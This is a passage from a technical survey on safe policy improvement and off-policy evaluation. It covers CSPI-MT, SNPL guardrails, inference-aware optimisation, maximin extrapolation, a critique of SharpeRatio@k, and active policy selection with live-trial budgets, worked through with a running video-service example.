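Cho, Pop and colleagues (2024) point out in *CSPI-MT* that High Confidence Policy Improvement ignores the uncertainty in the baseline's estimated value when it uses that estimate as the threshold. If the baseline's true value is 10 hours but it is estimated at 9.4 from an unlucky sample, a candidate worth 9.7 hours meets the threshold, and deploying it makes the service worse.

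Including the baseline's uncertainty doesn't have to make the test much weaker. Both estimates come from the same log, so they share much of the same luck. If their standard errors are $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the difference has standard error

$$\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}.$$

If the two estimates have standard errors of 0.5 hours and a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of their difference is $\sqrt{0.25 + 0.25 - 0.45} = 0.22$ hours. An analyst who treated the estimates as independent would get 0.71. If the candidate looks half an hour better than the baseline, the 95% lower bound on the improvement is 0.13 hours with the correct standard error and −0.66 hours assuming independence. An analyst who assumed independence would need ten times as much data to reach the same precision.

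The analyst doesn't have to estimate the correlation separately. If the baseline is also the behaviour policy, each logged episode with weight $w_i$ and return $G_i$ gives one observation of the difference:

$$D_i = (w_i - 1)\,G_i.$$

The average of the $D_i$ is an estimate of $J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)$, and its standard error is the standard deviation of the $D_i$ divided by $\sqrt n$. Replacing the 1 with 0.9 tests the 90% rule. Episodes in which the candidate would have acted as the baseline did have weights near 1 and add almost no noise, so the gain is largest for candidates that resemble the baseline. The gain is small in the running example because the baseline's standard error is already close to zero.

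A direct comparison can also remain valid despite some changes over time. If viewing falls by two hours in summer under every policy, a threshold of 10 hours is out of date, but the differences between policies are still correct.

### Testing more than one candidate

Cho and colleagues apply this idea to threshold policies, which give a treatment to everyone whose score reaches a cutoff. Two such policies treat people differently only if their scores lie between the two cutoffs, so everyone else contributes exactly zero to the difference. For the people in between, the method uses doubly robust estimates of the treatment's effect.

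The method, CSPI, still uses a fifth of the data for selection and four-fifths for testing. It scores each policy by multiplying its estimated improvement by its estimated probability of passing the test, and selects the policy with the highest score. In the running example, with a required improvement of zero, A has an estimated improvement of 2.0 hours and about a 23% chance of passing, for a score of 0.45. B scores 1.5 and C scores 0.8, so CSPI tests B.

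A choice made on a fifth of the data is unstable, so the extended version, CSPI-MT, tests several cutoffs. It starts with the one most likely to pass and adds cutoffs with larger estimated improvements as long as it predicts that all of them will pass together. Testing several policies requires wider bounds, but neighbouring cutoffs result in treating nearly the same people, so their errors are highly correlated and the bounds widen only a little. The method simulates these correlated errors to calculate how wide the bounds must be. If several cutoffs pass, it picks the one with the highest estimate on the full dataset.

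In two simulations with a permitted error of 5%, both versions approved a policy more than twice as often as High Confidence Policy Improvement with a $t$ test. On records from a French trial of job counselling, with age as the score, they approved one about 50% more often. At the strictest error levels, the expected improvement was at least four times as large.

A version of the older method with a finite-sample guarantee approved none of the candidates in any of these tests, although at least half were better than the baseline. This is partly because Cho and colleagues adapted the method to use a Hoeffding-type bound, which is much looser than the original truncated bound. The truncated bound requires non-negative values, and differences can be negative.

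In another simulation, the baseline was the best policy available, so any change was a mistake. Choosing the policy with the highest estimate led to one worse than the baseline more than 80% of the time, while all the tests stayed within their permitted error rates. The simulation is a harder check than the mountain car task, but the new method's guarantee still holds only for large samples.

### Guardrail outcomes

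A policy can improve the outcome it was designed for and damage another. Firms call the outcome they want to improve the goal and the outcomes they want to protect guardrails. Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *SNPL*, require every guardrail to hold at once. Let $V_j(\pi)$ be the average of outcome $j$ under policy $\pi$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let $\kappa_j$ be the share of the baseline's value that the policy must keep. The chance that the procedure returns a policy with

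$$V_j(\pi) - \kappa_j V_j(\pi_0) < 0$$

for any guardrail $j$ must be at most $\alpha$. Setting $\kappa_j = 1$ allows no deterioration. The goal can be a guardrail too, in which case the policy must also be no worse than the baseline on the goal. For costs, where lower is better, the method uses upper bounds instead.

Large sets of candidates make this difficult. Splitting the data leaves little for each part, and correcting for thousands of policies makes every bound very wide. SNPL uses the whole dataset twice and relies on random noise to limit the resulting bias:

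1. For each policy, compute a lower bound on the margin for every guardrail and take the smallest.
2. Add random noise to this number, and keep the policy if the result exceeds a threshold that is also noisy. Stop after keeping a set number of policies, such as ten.
3. Recompute the bounds for the policies kept, at a stricter error level.
4. Among those whose margins all have lower bounds above zero, return the one with the highest estimated goal. If there are none, return the baseline.

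The noise works as it does in differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics without revealing individual records. Replacing one person's record changes the probability of keeping any particular set of policies by a factor of at most $e^{\epsilon}$. The choice of policies therefore cannot depend heavily on the luck of the people in the log. With $\epsilon = \gamma/\sqrt n$, the stricter error level in step 3 is

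$$\alpha' = (\alpha - \delta)\exp\left(-\frac{\gamma^2}{2} - \gamma\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2}}\right),$$

where the analyst may pick any $\delta$ between 0 and $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 10\%$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, the values used in the experiments, the best choice of $\delta$ gives about 8%. If ten policies with two guardrails each share this 8% equally, the multiplier on the standard error is about 2.65 for normal errors. Sharing 10% among all 2,949 policies in the main experiment would require 4.15.

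That experiment used a randomised trial of text messages at a large technology company. The goal was user retention, which was not allowed to fall, and messaging costs could rise by at most 50%. With 12,000 observations and finite-sample guarantees, SNPL approved a policy in 99.3% of simulations, while data splitting and a correction over all candidates each did so in at most 34%. None of the policies that SNPL approved violated a guardrail. With 500 observations or fewer and large-sample bounds, up to 44% of the policies approved by one form of data splitting violated a guardrail.

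The advantage disappears when effects are large compared with the noise. In a simulation with 500 candidates and stronger effects, SNPL approved a policy in 19% of runs, compared with 63% when correcting for all candidates and 47% when setting aside a quarter of the data for selection. The added noise is worthwhile only if the alternatives are weak, so the choice of method depends on the number of candidates and the likely size of the effects.

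### Designing policies that a test can confirm

The tests above evaluate fixed candidates. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) accounts for the later test when designing the policy. It considers one-step decisions and scores a policy by its expected improvement over the behaviour policy and by its expected $z$-score. A policy with a higher $z$-score is more likely to pass the test, since the $z$-score is the improvement divided by the standard error of its importance sampling estimate.

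For a single treatment, let $\tau_n$ be the expected effect on person $n$ and $\eta_n$ the variance of that person's estimated effect. The best policies change each person's probability of treatment in proportion to $\tau_n/\eta_n$, up to the limits of 0 and 1. People with large, precisely measurable effects move furthest, and people with noisy outcomes stay near the behaviour policy. Moving everyone half as far would not help, because in a one-step problem this halves both the improvement and its standard error. (Over long episodes it does help, since the weights are products and their variance falls much faster.)

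In Bastani and colleagues' example, two people would benefit equally from treatment, but one person's outcomes are ten times as noisy as the other's. The logging policy assigned treatment by coin toss. A new policy that treats both people for certain has an expected $z$-score of 1.99. The expected $z$-score is 10.05 if the policy instead treats the person with less noisy outcomes for certain and raises the other's probability of treatment by only a hundredth as much. This second policy's improvement is about half as large, but the data are sufficient to confirm it.

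They applied the method to a trial that compared 22 text messages encouraging pharmacy patients to get a flu vaccine with a control condition. A model trained on about 475,000 patients predicted that sending each patient their best message would raise the vaccination rate by 20%. On about 203,000 other patients, the estimated gain was 3.5% and not statistically significant. One policy from the method had a similar gain that was significant at the 95% level, and another had half the gain, but it was significant at the 99% level. The second policy randomised the message for every patient.

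These results show that a small change in policy can make the same gain much easier to confirm. However, Bastani and colleagues identify the two policies by the significance levels they reached on the test data, whereas a firm must fix its policy before the test for the test to be valid. In their refugee simulations, the method found no significant gain when none was possible. When location had a small effect that varied between refugees, the method found gains significant at up to the 99% level, while the standard approach found no significant gains.

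### Baselines that never randomise

Many public rules are deterministic, so the log never shows what another decision would have done in the same situation. Importance weights are then useless. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, replace them with an assumption about how outcomes vary between similar cases. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the set of outcome models $M$ that satisfy the assumption and agree with the log. Their maximin rule chooses the policy with the largest improvement in the worst case:

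$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi}\, \min_{M \in \mathcal{M}} \left[J_M(\pi) - J(\pi_0)\right].$$

The baseline's improvement over itself is zero under every model, so if the baseline is among the candidates and the true model is in $\mathcal{M}$, the chosen policy is at least as good as the baseline.

For example, suppose the video service shows a documentary only to subscribers whose interest score is 4 or more. Subscribers with a score of 4 watch it for 0.7 hours on average, and those with a score of 3 watch the usual title for 0.5 hours. If average viewing of the documentary changes by at most 0.1 hours from one score to the next, subscribers with a score of 3 would watch it for at least 0.6 hours, so the service should lower the cutoff. If the change could be 0.3 hours, they might watch it for only 0.4 hours, so the service keeps its rule. With a finite log, the method also replaces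 the observed averages with confidence intervals, which makes it more likely to keep the baseline.

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to a risk assessment that judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, use when deciding whether to release people before trial. One component flags people as at risk of committing a violent crime if they score at least 4 points out of a possible 6. The data covered 1,891 cases, and the judge saw the assessment in about half of them. The result depended on how much worse a new violent crime is than flagging someone. If it is up to seven times as bad, the data supported raising the cutoff to 6 at an 80% confidence level, even under weak assumptions about how effects vary. This would flag 95% fewer people. At higher ratios the result depended more on the assumptions, and under one intermediate setting the method kept the existing cutoff once the ratio reached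 13.

The method found no reliable improvement to the other scores or to the bail recommendation. Some of these have so many levels that the log has little data to extrapolate from. The worst-case rule is conservative by design and can miss large gains. Ben-Michael and colleagues advise against it when the baseline randomises, because doubly robust methods then need weaker assumptions.

### Objections to relative safety

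A policy that is no worse than the baseline can still be harmful if the baseline is. Ben-Michael and colleagues stress that a lack of strong evidence for change does not make the existing policy desirable. A relative criterion limits only the additional harm, so a hospital with a dangerous current practice also needs a fixed threshold based on acceptable outcomes. Losses can also compound if each new policy becomes the next baseline. If each replacement may lose 10%, seven replacements can reduce the value to 48% of the original. Keeping the original baseline as the reference, or allowing no loss, prevents this compounding.

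An average can hide harm to a subgroup. In the running example, Policy B passes every test of average value but gives only 1.5 hours in a fifth of months. If those months belong to the same subscribers, and everyone averages 10 hours under the baseline, that group loses 8.5 hours a month while the others gain 4. The service can treat each group's average as a guardrail. The standard error of the estimate for a fifth of the subscribers is about 2.2 times that for all subscribers, other things being equal, so the test would detect an 8.5-hour loss but might miss a small one.

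Such guardrails protect only groups that the log identifies. *CSPI-MT* offers one way to look for these groups. If everyone currently receives a treatment and a cutoff passes the test, the treatment harms people below that cutoff on average. A rule that compares a policy's lower quantile with the baseline's doesn't require named groups. The baseline's 10% quantile is 9 hours, so only C, with an estimated quantile of 10, would pass, while A (3.5) and B (1.5) would fail. Neither rule determines whose interests count. Ben-Michael and colleagues note that their guarantee applies to the policy-maker's own measure of value and doesn't cover people who would weigh the outcomes differently.

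Strict tests also reject good policies. Suppose A's true value is 12 hours. A test on four-fifths of the log would find A better than the baseline at the 95% level only 23% of the time, so the service would usually forgo two hours per subscriber. If the test permitted a loss of 1 hour, A would pass 38% of the time. Better estimators and direct estimates of the difference can help without weakening the guarantee, but they cannot supply evidence that the log lacks. The right error rate also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A service that can reverse a bad recommendation policy within a month has less reason to insist on 95% confidence than a hospital changing the dose of a drug.

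## Shortlists, live tests and measures of selection risk

A live trial can supply the evidence that the log lacks about a policy such as A. Organisations that can run trials therefore often use offline estimates to shortlist policies and live results to make the final choice.

*Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* (Kiyohara, Kishimoto and colleagues, 2023) describes this workflow in two stages. Offline estimates are first used to screen out policies that look harmful and pick the $k$ most promising ones, where $k$ is the online evaluation budget. An A/B test then randomly assigns users to the shortlisted policies, and the policy with the best live results goes into production.

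Measuring each policy live to a standard error of 0.1 hours takes 8,000 subscriber-months for a shortlist of five, against about 410,000 for all 256 candidates. The optimiser's curse still applies to the live results, but much more weakly. If the five policies are equally good, the winner's live average is expected to be about 0.12 hours too high.

Every policy on the shortlist affects users during the live test, even though only the best one matters afterwards. Measures based only on the final choice leave out the effects of the other policies on those users.

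### Measuring the estimates and the shortlist

These measures require the candidates' true values, so researchers mostly compute them in simulations. Suppose the video service has five candidates, and its safety threshold is the baseline's value of 10 hours.

| Candidate | True value | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | 13 | 12 |
| P2 | 12 | 9.5 |
| P3 | 11 | 11 |
| P4 | 8 | 12.5 |
| P5 | 6 | 7 |

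With $k = 3$, the shortlist $\Pi_k$ consists of P4, P1 and P3. Here $m$ is the number of candidates, $\bar J$ is the safety threshold, and $d$ is the difference between a candidate's true and estimated rank.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | Average of $(\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi))^2$ over the candidates | 5.7 |
| Rank correlation | $1 - 6\sum d^2 / (m(m^2-1))$ | 0.3 |
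| Regret@k | Best true value among all candidates minus the best on the shortlist | 5 for $k=1$, 0 for $k=3$ |
| Best@k | Highest true value on the shortlist | 13 |
| Worst@k | Lowest true value on the shortlist | 8 |
| Safety violation rate@k | Share of shortlisted policies with $J(\pi) < \bar J$ | 1/3 |
| False pass rate | Among candidates with $J(\pi) < \bar J$, the share with $\hat J(\pi) \ge \bar J$ | 1/2 |
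| False rejection rate | Among candidates with $J(\pi) \ge \bar J$, the share with $\hat J(\pi) < \bar J$ | 1/3 |

SCOPE-RL implements all of these, and Kiyohara and colleagues note that the shortlist measures also work with CVaR in place of policy value. For a fixed set of candidates, regret@k and best@k contain the same information. Lengthening the shortlist can lower regret@k but never raise it, and the same is true of worst@k, so choosing $k$ means trading lower regret against a lower value for the worst policy on the shortlist.

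The safety violation rate is the share of shortlisted policies that are unsafe, and the false pass rate is the share of unsafe candidates that are shortlisted. P4 therefore makes the first rate one in three and the second one in two. Neither rate measures the size of the harm, since a policy worth 9.9 hours counts the same as one worth 2. Worst@k does reflect it, because it is the value of the worst policy on the shortlist.

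The SCOPE-RL paper and its online documentation define Type I and Type II errors in opposite ways, so readers have to check which convention applies to a reported error rate. In the paper, Kiyohara and colleagues define the Type I error rate as the false pass rate and the Type II error rate as the false rejection rate. In the documentation, a Type I error is a safe policy estimated as unsafe. Both conventions are possible because a Type I error means rejecting a true null hypothesis, and the null hypothesis can be either that the policy is unsafe or that it is safe. The documentation's bidding example doesn't show which convention applies, because both rates are zero. Reporting "false passes" and "false rejections" avoids the ambiguity.

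### SharpeRatio@k

Kiyohara and colleagues argue that the older measures of accuracy and regret overlook the risk of the live test, and propose a single score that includes it:

$$\text{SharpeRatio@}k = \frac{\text{best@}k - J(\pi_b)}{\text{std@}k}.$$

The numerator is how much the best shortlisted policy would improve on the behaviour policy. The denominator, std@k, is the standard deviation of the true values on the shortlist. The idea comes from the Sharpe ratio in finance, which divides an investment's gain over a risk-free asset by the variability of its price. In the example above, the shortlist's values of 8, 13 and 11 have a standard deviation of 2.06, so the score is $3/2.06 = 1.46$.

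The paper illustrates the measure with two hypothetical estimators, X and Y, that rank the same candidates. Both have a mean squared error of 11.3, a rank correlation of 0.413 and a regret@1 of zero. However, X underestimates some nearly optimal policies, while Y overestimates some poor ones and so puts worse policies on its three-policy shortlist. The numerator of SharpeRatio@3 is the same for both, but Y's shortlist has a larger spread, so X scores higher. This is a weakness of the older measures, because squared error treats overestimates and underestimates alike, although only an overestimate exposes users to a bad policy. Worst@3 would also distinguish the two estimators.

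The other illustration compares estimator W, which is conservative and consistently underestimates, with Z, which ranks policies at random. The conventional measures give them nearly the same scores. SharpeRatio@k is higher for W when the behaviour policy is worth 5, equal for the two at 10, and higher for Z at 15. Kiyohara and colleagues present this as sensible adaptation, because random selection is more likely to find a policy that beats a strong behaviour policy. But users also lose more from testing a poor candidate when the behaviour policy is strong, so a service worried about harm would want more caution at 15.

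The baseline's role in the score is also ambiguous. The paper counts the behaviour policy as a candidate and concludes that the score can never be negative, but that follows only if the behaviour policy is always on the shortlist. In the five-candidate example, an accurate estimate of 10 would rank it fourth, so it would miss a shortlist of three. If all three shortlisted policies were worse than the baseline, the score would be negative.

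### What the benchmark found

In their benchmark, Kiyohara and colleagues compared SharpeRatio@5 with the older measures on seven simulated control tasks. For each task, they trained policies with two algorithms and three neural networks, then added four levels of randomness, which gave 24 policies. In each experiment, they drew ten of these as candidates and evaluated them from 10,000 logged episodes, with ten random seeds per task. They scored five estimators: fitted Q evaluation, self-normalised versions of per-decision importance sampling and the doubly robust estimator, and two estimators that weight individual states and actions instead of whole sequences.

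The table counts the trials, out of ten per task, in which an older measure picked a different best estimator from SharpeRatio@5.

| Task | Rank correlation | Squared error | Regret@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Inverted pendulum | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| Hopper | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Swimmer | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| Cart-pole | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Mountain car | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Acrobot | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Total of 70 | 36 | 42 | 59 |

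With five estimators, a random pick would differ from the one ranked best by SharpeRatio@5 in about 56 of 70 trials, so regret@1 agreed with SharpeRatio@5 no more often than chance. Part of the disagreement arises because regret@1 evaluates only the top-ranked policy, while SharpeRatio@5 evaluates a shortlist of five. Regret@5 would have been a closer match. Estimators that rank the same policy first also tie on regret@1, which makes the choice of "best" estimator partly arbitrary.

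Two measures can put different estimators first but order the rest in broadly similar ways. On cart-pole, the ordering of estimators by rank correlation had a correlation of 0.71 with the ordering by SharpeRatio@5, yet the same estimator never came first on both measures.

On mountain car, marginal importance sampling, one of the state-and-action weighting methods, scored best on both squared error and regret. Its first choice was good, but for shortlists longer than three it was the worst of the five estimators at keeping poor policies out, a weakness that neither measure showed. Fitted Q evaluation scored best on rank correlation and SharpeRatio@7, but per-decision importance sampling scored best on SharpeRatio@4, so the best estimator depended on how many policies the live test would include.

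A low spread did not guarantee a high score. On the hopper task, fitted Q evaluation and marginal importance sampling produced shortlists with nearly the same small spread, but marginal importance sampling scored best of the five methods and fitted Q evaluation scored worst. Fitted Q evaluation had overestimated poor policies, so its shortlists were consistently bad.

Kiyohara and colleagues recommend testing at least four policies live, because the scores fluctuated a lot for $k \le 3$ and were mostly consistent from $k = 4$. This supports the advice only weakly, because a standard deviation computed from two or three values is bound to fluctuate, and longer shortlists drawn from ten candidates are bound to overlap. Any two shortlists of seven, for example, share at least four policies. The finding is about the stability of the score, and adding a fourth policy to a live test exposes more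 users to whatever is wrong with that policy.

The benchmark shows that SharpeRatio@k differs from the older measures, but not that choosing estimators by it leads to better outcomes, because the experiments include no separate measure of benefit and harm to compare the scores against.

### Problems with the ratio

There seems to be no published criticism of SharpeRatio@k, and no later measure that has replaced it, but small examples expose several problems. Suppose the baseline is worth 10 hours. One shortlist has policies worth 20, 10 and 10 hours, and another has policies worth 11, 10 and 10. The scores are

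$$\frac{20-10}{4.71} = 2.12 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{11-10}{0.471} = 2.12.$$

No policy in either shortlist does worse than the baseline on average, and one shortlist leads to ten times the improvement of the other, but they score the same. In general, if one policy beats the baseline and the other $k-1$ match it exactly, the score is $k/\sqrt{k-1}$, whatever the size of the improvement. Above $k=2$ the score rises with $k$, so adding seven more copies of the baseline to the shortlist of three would raise it from 2.12 to 3.33.

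Ignoring scale makes sense in finance because an investor can borrow money to multiply a small, steady gain, but a video service has no way to multiply a one-hour improvement by ten.

Because the score treats spread as risk, it can also fall when a policy does better. A shortlist worth 12, 11.5 and 11.5 hours scores 8.5, but if the best policy were worth 15 hours instead, the score would drop to 3.0. A shortlist can also score well despite including a harmful policy. Values of 11, 10.4 and 9.9 hours score 2.22, although the best policy adds only one hour and the worst is below the baseline. Values of 20, 10 and 10 score lower, at 2.12.

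When all the policies on the shortlist have the same value, the spread is zero and the score is undefined. This always happens for $k = 1$. It also happens for three policies worth 12 hours each, though few shortlists would be safer or more useful. Nearly equal values are almost as problematic because the small spread makes the score very large. For example, values of 12, 12 and 11.9 score 42.

A service that knows the size of its test can calculate the consequences directly. Suppose $n$ subscribers try each shortlisted policy for a month, the test identifies the best one, and $N$ subscriber-months under that policy follow. If the best policy beats the baseline, the total change in viewing is

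$$n\sum_{\pi\in\Pi_k}\left[J(\pi) - J(\pi_b)\right] + N\left[\text{best@}k - J(\pi_b)\right].$$

With $n = 1{,}600$ and $N = 100{,}000$, the shortlist whose policies are worth 20, 10 and 10 hours gains about a million hours, and the one whose policies are worth 11, 10 and 10 gains about a hundred thousand. For P4, P1 and P3, the test adds a net 3,200 hours, because the gains from P1 and P3 exceed the loss from P4, and deployment adds 300,000 hours.

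When many more people will use the winner than take part in the test, the second term dominates the total, so regret@k matters most. The first term matters more if the test is large compared with later use, as it might be for a treatment for a rare disease. But totals let one person's gain cancel another's loss. Kiyohara and colleagues advise giving SharpeRatio@k precedence in medicine because, they argue, it is the only measure they compare that accounts for safety. Worst@k and the safety violation rate, which their library reports, seem better suited to assessing safety because improvements elsewhere on the shortlist can't offset a harmful policy in either measure.

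### Active offline policy selection

An ordinary A/B test gives every shortlisted policy the same number of users. *Active Offline Policy Selection* (Konyushkova, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that instead selects after each live episode which policy to run next. The method starts from an off-policy estimate for every candidate and aims to minimise the regret of the final choice.

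The method relies on a Gaussian process, a model that treats all the candidates' values as jointly normal, so that evidence about one policy also changes the estimates for others. How much it changes them depends on how similarly the policies act. For two policies $\pi_i$ and $\pi_j$, let $\bar d_{ij}$ be the average distance between their actions over a sample of logged states. If the actions are discrete, this is the share of states in which the two policies choose differently. The prior covariance between their values is

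$$K_{ij} = \sigma^2 \exp(-\bar d_{ij}/\ell),$$

where the variance $\sigma^2$ and the length scale $\ell$ are fitted to the data. With $\ell = 0.5$, policies that differ in 10% of states have a correlation of 0.82, and policies that differ in 80% of states have one of 0.20.

Each candidate's offline estimate enters as one noisy observation with variance $\sigma_{\text{off}}^2$, and each live return as another with variance $\sigma_{\text{live}}^2$. If candidate $j$ has had $N_j$ live episodes with average return $\bar r_j$, the combined observation is

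$$y_j = \frac{\hat J_j/\sigma_{\text{off}}^2 + N_j\bar r_j/\sigma_{\text{live}}^2}{1/\sigma_{\text{off}}^2 + N_j/\sigma_{\text{live}}^2},$$

and its variance $\Lambda_{jj}$ is 1 divided by the denominator. If the offline estimates have a standard error of 2 hours and single months a standard deviation of 4, an offline estimate counts as much as four live months. With $y$ measured from the prior mean, the updated means and covariances are

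$$\mathbf m = K(K+\Lambda)^{-1}\mathbf y, \qquad \Sigma = K - K(K+\Lambda)^{-1}K.$$

For example, suppose every policy has a prior mean of 10 hours and a prior standard deviation of 1. The only evidence so far is one policy's combined observation of 12 hours, with a standard error of 1. That policy's estimate rises to 11.0. The estimate rises to 10.8 for a policy whose correlation with the observed policy is 0.82, and to 10.2 for one whose correlation is 0.20.

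The method runs the next live episode with the policy that has the highest upper bound, $m_j + \sqrt{\beta\,\Sigma_{jj}}$, where $\beta$ sets the weight on uncertainty. When the budget runs out, it recommends the policy with the highest mean. Choosing optimistically is suitable during the trials because the service can still drop a policy that does badly, but the final choice lacks that safeguard.

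In the running example, the 95% upper bounds were 15.3 hours for A, 12.0 for B and 10.9 for C, so A gets the first trials even though it ranks last by lower bound. Suppose the first three subscribers on A watch 13.5, 13.5 and 3.5 hours in a month. If the service treats the policies as independent, combining these results with the log lowers A's estimate from 12.0 to about 11.1, with a standard error of 1.4. A's upper bound is now 13.5, which is still the highest, so the next subscriber also gets A.

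Konyushkova and colleagues tested the method on nine simulated control tasks with 50 candidates each, and on four simulated robot-arm tasks and three Atari games with 200 each. They compared it with choosing the highest offline estimate and with spreading live episodes evenly over the candidates. Spreading episodes evenly did worse than using the offline estimates alone over the range of budgets considered, because returns from single episodes were too noisy. The active method overtook the offline estimates after a modest number of episodes. On the robot-arm tasks, its regret fell to less than half that of the offline estimates within 100 episodes, although there were 200 candidates.

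All three ingredients contributed. Removing the offline estimates always made the results considerably worse, and modelling the similarity between policies helped in 11 of 12 comparisons. Going from 25 robot-arm policies to 200 left the method's regret nearly unchanged because the extra policies added little variety, while spreading the live tests evenly across policies gave much worse results than before.

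The researchers also chose among policies for a real robot that stacks objects, drawing 20 candidates at a time from 36. Fitted Q evaluation already ranked these policies very well. The active method reached a lower regret in fewer than 200 evaluations, but its results varied a lot between runs, and each evaluation required five stacking attempts, one for each group of objects. Separately, the researchers used the model to predict the quality of 69 saved versions of the best policy and tested the five most promising. All five beat the previous best, by 1.6% to 5%.

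With 50 live episodes, the method improved on all eight kinds of offline estimate, but with the worst of them it could do worse than with no offline estimates. The model also assumes that every candidate's offline estimate is equally noisy and that the errors are independent. In the running example, the standard errors range from 0.05 to 2.0 and all the estimates come from one log, so a service using the method should at least give each candidate its own variance.

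*Enhancing Offline Model-Based RL via Active Model Selection* (2025) applies the same kind of search one step earlier, to choose among learned models of the environment. It judges each model by the live returns of the policy trained in it. About 20 to 50 live episodes significantly improved results on simulated locomotion and robot-arm tasks.

### Dividing a live budget between testing and fine-tuning

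Live episodes can also serve as new training data to improve a policy. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, study how to divide a fixed budget between finding the best policy and improving policies. The best candidate before fine-tuning (further training) may not be the best afterward, and fine-tuning sometimes makes a policy worse.

How much risk to take depends on how many fine-tuning attempts remain. In one example, fine-tuning one policy gives a value of 1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise 0. Fine-tuning another gives 3 or 2 with probability 0.1 each and otherwise 0. Only the best result counts. With one attempt left and nothing achieved, the reliable policy is the better choice because its expected value is 0.9, against 0.5 for the risky one. With three attempts left, trying the risky policy first is slightly better, with an expected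 final value of 1.527 against 1.521, since there will probably be time to fall back on the reliable one.

Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Fine-tune and evaluate every candidate once.
2. For each candidate, fit a straight line to its last few evaluations and extrapolate to get a forecast $\tilde v$ with an uncertainty $\tilde s$.
3. Let $v^*$ be the best evaluation so far. Pick the candidate with the smallest $(v^* - \tilde v)/\tilde s$, which is the one that needs the least luck to beat $v^*$.
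4. Fine-tune and evaluate that candidate, and repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out.

If the best evaluation so far is 80, a candidate with a forecast of 75 and an uncertainty of 5 scores 1.0, while one with a forecast of 60 and an uncertainty of 25 scores 0.8. The algorithm picks the second candidate, which has the lower score.

The experiments covered nine simulated environments and 23 datasets, with 16 candidates per dataset. Each round used 4,000 interaction steps for training and 1,000 for evaluation, out of a budget of a million. On the scale below, 0 is the value of acting at random and 100 is the best value any candidate could have reached with perfect foresight.

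| Use of the live budget | 1,000,000 steps | 750,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Active selection and fine-tuning | 82.3 | 76.6 |
| Fine-tune one randomly chosen candidate | 64.3 | 63.2 |
| Fine-tune all candidates equally | 63.1 | 60.8 |
| Best candidate, no fine-tuning | 28.6 | 28.9 |
| Random candidate, no fine-tuning | 16.3 | 16.4 |

Active selection had the highest average in all nine environments. Its lead was largest on the hopper task, where it scored 87.2 against 53.0 for a single random candidate. It scored lower on the swimmer (64.6) and four-legged robot (53.6) tasks, where policies often show no progress for a long time and the algorithm can use up its budget switching between them. With the smaller budget, fine-tuning one random candidate beat active selection on several datasets. The lead doesn't depend much on the number of evaluations behind each forecast, since four other settings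 lowered the overall score by 1.3 to 5.6 points.

Bozkurt and colleagues describe the standard procedure as fine-tuning the candidate with the highest estimated value, but the baseline in their experiments fine-tunes a candidate picked at random. A stronger baseline would run a short live test and then fine-tune the winner, and the results don't show how much this would reduce their method's lead.

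### Harm during the trials

Success in both live methods depends only on the final policy, so the returns of the people or machines in the trials don't count. The policies in these trials can be very bad. In Bozkurt and colleagues' maze tasks, before fine-tuning, the average candidate did worse than acting at random, and in one maze so did the best candidate. Their algorithm gives every candidate live interaction at the start without offline screening, which does no harm in a simulator.

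Konyushkova and colleagues rely on a controller to stop the robot if a policy attempts something dangerous. The resulting low return then discourages further trials of that policy. A recommender system or a hospital has no equivalent device that reliably intervenes before harm occurs. The paper suggests constrained versions of the search as an alternative but doesn't test any.

An exploration budget limits the total loss. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* and *Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Bandits* (2026) both use one for repeated one-step decisions. In each round, the algorithm compares an optimistic option, which has the highest upper bound, with a cautious option, which has the highest lower bound. Credit accumulates whenever the cautious option's lower bound exceeds a safety threshold. The algorithm takes the optimistic option only if the accumulated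 credit can cover the possible loss.

*Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* sets the threshold at the cautious option's initial lower bound minus $\alpha\beta$, with

$$\beta = \frac{\sum_i \sqrt{m_i}}{m}\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)},$$

where $m_i$ is the number of logged observations of option $i$ and $m$ is their total. This $\beta$ is the average confidence width over the logged observations, and $\alpha$ sets how much the service is willing to risk. A larger $\alpha$ lowers the threshold and leaves more room for exploration. The 2026 work extends the approach to options described by features, where data about one option also inform the others. Finding the two options in each round then requires solving a kind of optimisation problem that is intractable in general.

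In the running example, with a threshold of 10 hours, each subscriber on B adds about 1.0 hour of credit because B's lower bound is 11.0. Each subscriber on A uses 1.3 hours of that credit because A's lower bound is 8.7. The service can therefore put about ten subscribers on A for every thirteen on B. This ratio changes as live results move the bounds.

The size of the first trial matters as much as the choice of policy. If A's true value were at its lower bound, a test on 1,600 subscribers would lose about 2,100 hours of viewing, while a pilot with 30 would lose about 39. The pilot would still measure A's average with a standard error of about 0.65 hours, a third of the current standard error. Screening A out beforehand would avoid even that loss, but would also remove the policy for which a live test would be most informative.

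Neither a pilot nor an exploration budget protects individual subscribers. If the log's estimate of A's returns is right, four or five of the 30 would have a month with only 3.5 hours of viewing, and credit earned from subscribers on B doesn't help them. Some of them may cancel, and a month-long trial would record that as one bad month even though the loss continues. Fine-tuning the policy on live data adds another risk, because the lower bound from an offline safety test applies only to the policy the service tested. After fine-tuning, the service needs a new test or a rule for stopping the trial.

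## Choosing the estimator and the limits of logged data

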